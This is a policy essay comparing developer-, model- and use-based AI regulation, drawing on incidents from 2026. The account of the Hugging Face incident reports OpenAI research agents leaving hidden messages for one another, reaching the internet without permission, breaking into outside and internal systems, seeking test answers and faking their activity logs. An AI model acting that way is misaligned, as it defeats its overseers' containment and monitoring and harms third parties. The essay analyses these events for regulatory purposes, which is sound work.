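When one model (the student) learns from a stronger one (the teacher), laws typically don't count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total. Epoch AI criticises this gap. In the table's last row, the student may be almost as capable as Alder's model, yet its official total could be a fortieth as large.

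One remedy, adding the teacher's compute to the student's, would cover far too many models. Researchers have distilled useful abilities with only 1,000 examples, and if those examples came from Alder's model, a student project would count as a model of more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Almost every new model also learns something from older ones, because AI-written text is all over the internet. The Commission excludes publicly available synthetic data from the count because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

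A legislature could instead cover student models that roughly match their teachers, as New York's RAISE Act did before the legislature removed the clause. Someone would then have to test both models, and a developer might deny having used the teacher at all. A company that offers its model through an API may notice a customer collecting huge numbers of answers, so a law could require it to look for this, but no such check is possible if the teacher's weights are public.

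For these reasons, a distilled model may be easier to regulate by its capabilities than by its origin. The EU's designation power allows this in principle, though the Commission is not known to have used it.

### The case for open release

Open models have advantages over closed ones besides price. A hospital can run one on its own computers, so no patient data goes to an outside company. The model also stays the same until the hospital decides to change it, whereas the provider of a closed model can alter or retire it at any time. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal.

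In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $0.28 for each task it solved reliably, while Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar ability, cost $12.50 for the same tasks. Attackers also benefit from the lower price.

Publishing a model's weights helps safety research because some experiments require them. Outside researchers could study DeepSeek's R1 closely soon after its release, which they could not do with a closed rival. Open release also spreads power. If only a few companies control the best models, everyone else depends on their prices, their rules and their continued interest in a given language or disease.

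Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in summer 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks he overstates this, because a criminal group can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot. The example shows that open models can help a skilled technology company defend itself, but a hospital without a security team would gain much less.

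### The debate on marginal risk

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare an open model with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one approach, which is to assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to that from existing models and other technologies. By this standard, the case against publishing Ergo is weak, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and more capable. A criminal would have gained little from Ergo, while legitimate users would have lost a real benefit if Amazon had held it back.

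This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but small increases can add up. If each new open model raised the chance of a serious attack by 5% relative to the one before, the chance would more than double after 15 releases, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

A regulator could avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the best open model of January 2026. But the fifteenth developer would then be held back for risks that the other fourteen had mostly created, and stopping it would do little to reduce them. A regulator could use the fixed comparison to decide when society needs stronger defences, because it tracks total risk better, and use the moving comparison, which is fairer to that developer, to decide whether to block a particular release.

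The comparison must also account for safeguards. An open model that matches a closed model released three months earlier still adds risk if the closed model's developer monitors users and bans those who misuse it. A cautious criminal would avoid the closed model, so their closest alternative is the best existing open model.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. This record is some evidence about the safety of the weaker models of earlier years, but is much less informative about a future open model with the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. The paper also notes that the ten most downloaded open models differ greatly in capability, which is a good reason to assess models individually instead of making one rule for all open weights.

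The US government has so far done neither. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary framework for cyber-risk reviews covers certain closed frontier models but reportedly not open ones, even though developers cannot withdraw an open model if a later test finds a serious danger.

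## Which approach best matches the risks of frontier systems?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model on purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of a model it had never released, and agents running on it broke into Hugging Face. Real incidents like this one make it easier to compare rules on developers, models and uses. Five questions help:

- Does the rule cover the dangerous case?
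- Does it leave harmless cases alone?
- Does it apply early enough to prevent the harm?
- Does it put the duty on someone who is able to act?
- Does it stay accurate as the technology changes?

A rule that does well on one criterion often does badly on another. Requiring a licence from everyone who trains a model would cover every dangerous developer, but also thousands of harmless ones. A law that applied only after someone was hurt would spare the harmless developers but come too late to prevent the injury.

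### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and stopped it without outside help. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the intrusion "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face then published a 23-page report on what Fortune (2026) called the first significant autonomous AI hack.

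OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when OpenAI was training several new research models with reinforcement learning. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal software service, and some reached the internet without permission. One OpenAI team saw signs of both in late May, but the managers who dealt with the service's later problems did not know how much the agents were communicating. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI restarted its tests of the models' hacking ability.

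By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and they soon got back onto the internet. The test had 898 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed, 93% were among those 198. Agents searched other companies' systems for the answers. They got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and then into dozens of Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. They also attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of one group of machines. OpenAI noticed on 19 July and connected its models to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

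About 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated to attack an outside company, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. In many cases the attack didn't even help the agents cheat, because they already had the answers. They had read that the test also checked how an answer was found, but OpenAI's version did not.

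OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It also was not using its software for monitoring a model's written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make them over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI was therefore well placed to prevent the attack, largely with tools it already had.

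### Which model attacked, and whether OpenAI had to report it

According to OpenAI's technical report, two models took part. The main one was a research model that the company never intended to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents repeated one of the break-in methods and copied some private test data to a public page. MacCarthy and Beier describe the models as unreleased, but in July OpenAI called only the research model "pre-release".

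California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, Mission Local reports. The law mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm.

The law excludes a model's deception of its developer only when it occurs in a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion does not cover its test, contrary to KQED's report. According to Mission Local, an investigation published on 26 August by METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. If it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and if the model was above the compute threshold, OpenAI may have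 had to report the attack after all.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's research model was above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI describes the model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no compute figure for either. McCandlish said in December that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but his figure covers only Claude models, so it does not show whether the threshold, used alone, would have missed OpenAI's model. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires reports only on incidents involving a developer's "frontier models", so if the research model took less than 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, however serious it was.

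State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The final version of SB 1047 also required more than 10^26 FLOP, so his claim probably depends on the same missing compute figure.

A duty to report within 15 days would not have made OpenAI disclose the attack any sooner, because the company went public two days after its first alert. The duty would have mattered more for the warning signs in May. If California had required a report whenever a model got out of a test environment, and the law had covered this model, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by mid-June, almost four weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. The state had no power to stop the tests, but officials could have asked why they were continuing.

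OpenAI once opposed California's SB 53 but has since asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The state's attorney general has announced an investigation into the attack.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

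SB 53 probably did not require a report on this breach either, since its minor effects fell far short of death or catastrophe. A broader law might still not have helped Australia in June. The time limit for reporting usually starts when the developer discovers the problem, which may be months after it happens. California's emergency office also keeps the reports it receives confidential, so a report filed there would not necessarily have reached the Australian government.

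A model-based law would again depend on training compute, which OpenAI does not generally publish for its models. A law on how companies handle health data could make the portal's operator improve its security, but it would not make OpenAI contain its agents.

### Five harms compared

Frontier systems can also help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. Thieves can steal a model's weights or the research methods behind it. A bank or employer can use a model in decisions that treat people unfairly. The table rates each approach by how well a carefully drafted law could deal with each harm, though laws already in force often do worse.

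| Harm | Rules on developers | Rules on models | Rules on uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack another company during internal tests, as with Hugging Face | Good: they can require secure testing, whatever the model's compute | Partial: the model must be covered, and the duties must start before release | Poor: a developer's own tests are not normally a regulated use |
| An agent breaches a foreign government's system, as with Medicare | Partial: they can require containment, but the report may not reach the country affected | Partial: the same problem, and the model must be covered | Poor: they can make the portal safer, but cannot make the developer control the agent |
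| A model helps with a biological or cyber attack | Partial: they cover the largest developers but miss capable small ones | Good if capability tests trigger them, partial if compute does | Poor: attackers ignore them, and criminal law usually acts afterwards |
| Someone steals weights or research secrets | Good: they can require security and staff vetting across the company | Partial: they can protect a covered model's weights, but a method may belong to no single model | Poor: the theft happens before any regulated use |
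| A bank or employer makes unfair automated decisions | Poor: the developer rarely sees the decisions | Poor: the same model can be fair in one tool and unfair in another | Good: the bank or employer can check its results and explain them |

Rules on developers do best on two rows of the table, but that count is weak evidence for the approach as a whole because it depends on which harms were chosen. Two of the five are incidents at OpenAI, and a housing charity's list would probably include more harms that call for rules on uses. The reasons given in the cells are more useful than the totals.

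The Hugging Face attack shows both the appeal and the limits of rules on developers. The most important failures were company decisions, such as restarting the tests in July and leaving the monitors off. No test result or compute figure for the model would have revealed them. But OpenAI was already subject to SB 53 and had signed the EU's Code of Practice, and neither prevented the attack. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

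A law could also give a regulator the power to demand records, so it would not have to accept the terms that METR and Redwood accepted in this case. OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, even though it had seen problems in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company handled the incident.

Existing law falls well short of the table's "good" rating for theft. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that SB 53 treats stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If spies copied the weights of a frontier model from Alder, the hypothetical developer, Alder might not have to tell California until somebody got hurt. By then the spies could have made many more copies.

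Stolen research methods can also weaken a compute threshold. Suppose spies steal a method that makes training three times as efficient. They could then use about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model that took 10^26, and their model would be below California's threshold. Company-wide security therefore helps keep model-based rules accurate.

### Where rules on developers and models tie

Rules on developers and rules on models often cover the same cases. If OpenAI trained its research model with more than 10^26 FLOP, either kind of law could have required the company to contain and monitor the model during testing, provided the duties started before release. The choice between them would have mattered only if the model was below that threshold.

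The two approaches also address the risk of models helping with attacks about equally well, at least for the newest abilities. These abilities mostly appear first in models from large companies, which any sensible spending threshold would cover. A capability test works better once a smaller developer catches up, because it applies to a model regardless of who built it.

But the Hugging Face attack also reveals a problem with relying on capability tests. Evaluators often test one agent at a time, whereas OpenAI's agents pooled discoveries and computing power from separate test runs. OpenAI found that this made them far more capable than any one agent would have been. A model could therefore pass a test as a single agent and still be dangerous in a group of 700. In its technical report, OpenAI warns that attackers may start using such groups deliberately. Kinniment and colleagues describe a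 further difficulty, which is that capabilities are hard to measure while they are changing quickly.

The other problem is that a test can itself cause harm. OpenAI ran this one to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they would need before release, and it reduced their safeguards to get an accurate result. A law that only required more tests like this would create more opportunities for an escape. Any law that requires companies to test for dangerous abilities should therefore also require them to contain the tests.

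### Will dangerous abilities stay with a few companies?

The choice between a company trigger and a model trigger depends heavily on how long only a few companies will have dangerous models. OpenAI wrote in August that many other companies' models, including open ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities". If so, a law that covers only the largest developers will soon miss much of the danger.

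The answer depends partly on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose a model costs $160 million to train, the higher of the earlier estimates for 10^26 FLOP, and a smaller developer can afford a training run of $10 million. The cost has to fall by a factor of 16. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, this takes

log 16 / log 6 ≈ 1.5 years

At 1.8-fold a year, the lowest of the earlier estimates, it takes about 4.7 years. Cheaper chips or distillation could shorten both times. In the fast case, the large companies would keep the ability to themselves for about as long as most of the SAFE AI Act's measures take to start. In the slow case, a company-based law would have several years to work.

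backslashN reads Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If developers can train frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller clusters that nobody monitors may be enough. Another commenter adds that secret projects would be easier than the designers of one such plan had assumed. Nesov replies that it depends how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's next large training run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifteen times California's threshold.

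Both sides may be right, because they are partly talking about different abilities. Many developers may soon have models that can hack as well as OpenAI's could in July 2026, while newer abilities still appear first at the companies that can afford the largest training runs. A company trigger would then remain useful for each new danger until smaller developers caught up, when capability tests would have to take over. Once people can download a model with the dangerous ability, defences against attack matter more than either trigger.

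Such forecasts matter much less for unfair decisions, because a bank has the same duties to job applicants no matter who built the model.

### Ways to combine the approaches

The most obvious combination uses each approach where it works best. Company-level rules would require large developers to secure their research, monitor their agents and report serious incidents. Capability tests would determine which models need extra safeguards. Sector-specific rules would cover how banks, employers and hospitals use AI.

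This design would place each duty on an organisation that could act at the time. Alder would have to secure its laboratories before it started training in January, and test the model during and after training. When its engineers connected the model to new tools in June and found that it could break into networks, Alder would have to report the discovery and test the model again, even though release was still three months away. The bank's duties would begin the following February, when it built its hiring tool.

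A legislature would also have to decide how to combine the triggers. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with both a large training run and high revenue, which keeps the law narrow. A law that applied when a developer met *any one* of several conditions would miss fewer developers. The table compares SB 53 with two such laws, using a spending threshold of $1 billion a year and a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

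| Case | Large training run and high revenue, as in SB 53 | High spending or a large training run | Either of those, or a dangerous test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's second model, trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Mostly not covered | Covered, because of Alder's spending | Covered |
| Safe Superintelligence, if it spends more than $1 billion a year | Not covered by the main duties | Covered | Covered |
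| A small developer's efficient model that can help with cyberattacks | Not covered | Not covered | Covered once somebody tests it |
| A retailer's own shopping assistant | Not covered | Not covered, unless the retailer also does frontier research | Probably not covered |

The broadest version looks best here, but somebody has to test the small developer's model. Testing is easy enough when the weights are open, and government institutes already do it. To test a closed model, the regulator would need to know that the developer exists and have the power to demand access. Requiring every small developer to test its own models would cover more of them, but it would burden many harmless companies.

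California is considering expanding its own combination of approaches. In November 2026 a state agency recommended a much stronger framework, on the advice of four outside experts including Gillian Hadfield, who proposed the national register of frontier models. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes baseline standards set by the state, independent testing during training and deployment, and wider incident reporting. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap how much AI is used to design its own successors without human input. That cap would have to apply to the developer, because it concerns how a company uses its models in research. Kaplan agrees that developers must avoid this kind of self-improvement without human oversight, though he was writing about voluntary measures.

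These proposals would cover many of the failures at OpenAI, including the weak containment and the missing report. The summary refers to standards for "all AI companies", a much broader group than SB 53 covers. If that includes every start-up, the standards would have to be light or vary with the risk.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says it is still an open question which companies California's policies should cover, and predicts that early choices will shape how the state manages risks for years. The state already has a reason to revisit its definitions. According to the California Department of Technology, "frontier developer" should apply to companies that are themselves at the frontier of AI development. A company at the frontier whose best models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train clearly fits that purpose, even if it no longer meets the compute threshold.

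Another Californian proposal, a ballot initiative that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January, would rely much more on a company trigger. It would create a state commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined to include companies above a certain scale that do substantial AI research in California. The initiative could cover a developer's whole business without depending on one model. But a developer might try to avoid the commission by moving its research to another state. A rule based on serving Californian customers would be harder to escape.

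### What overlap costs

Combining rules creates extra work. If all the laws had broader incident definitions, an attack like the one on Hugging Face could require separate reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, with different deadlines and forms. Staff would have to write them while still trying to stop the attack. Regulators could reduce this work by accepting one shared report and asking for local details later.

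Regulators also need to be able to review the reports they receive. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity problems, and GovAI lists sorting incident reports as one of the main problems the state must solve. A duty limited to agents that escape a test environment or enter someone else's system would probably be manageable for a state agency, because the governor's office counts only "dozens" of recent cases in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

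Overlapping duties can also make it less clear who should act. Alder might assume the bank will check the hiring tool for bias, while the bank assumes Alder has already checked the model. A law can avoid this by giving each a separate task. Alder could document the model's known weaknesses, and the bank could test how the finished tool ranks its own applicants.

These costs are proportionally largest for smaller companies, because a document takes roughly as long to write at a company with 50 employees as at one with 5,000. This is a reason to exempt small developers from the company-wide duties, but a weaker reason to exempt them from testing a model likely to be dangerous, since the harm from a cyberattack does not depend on the developer's size.
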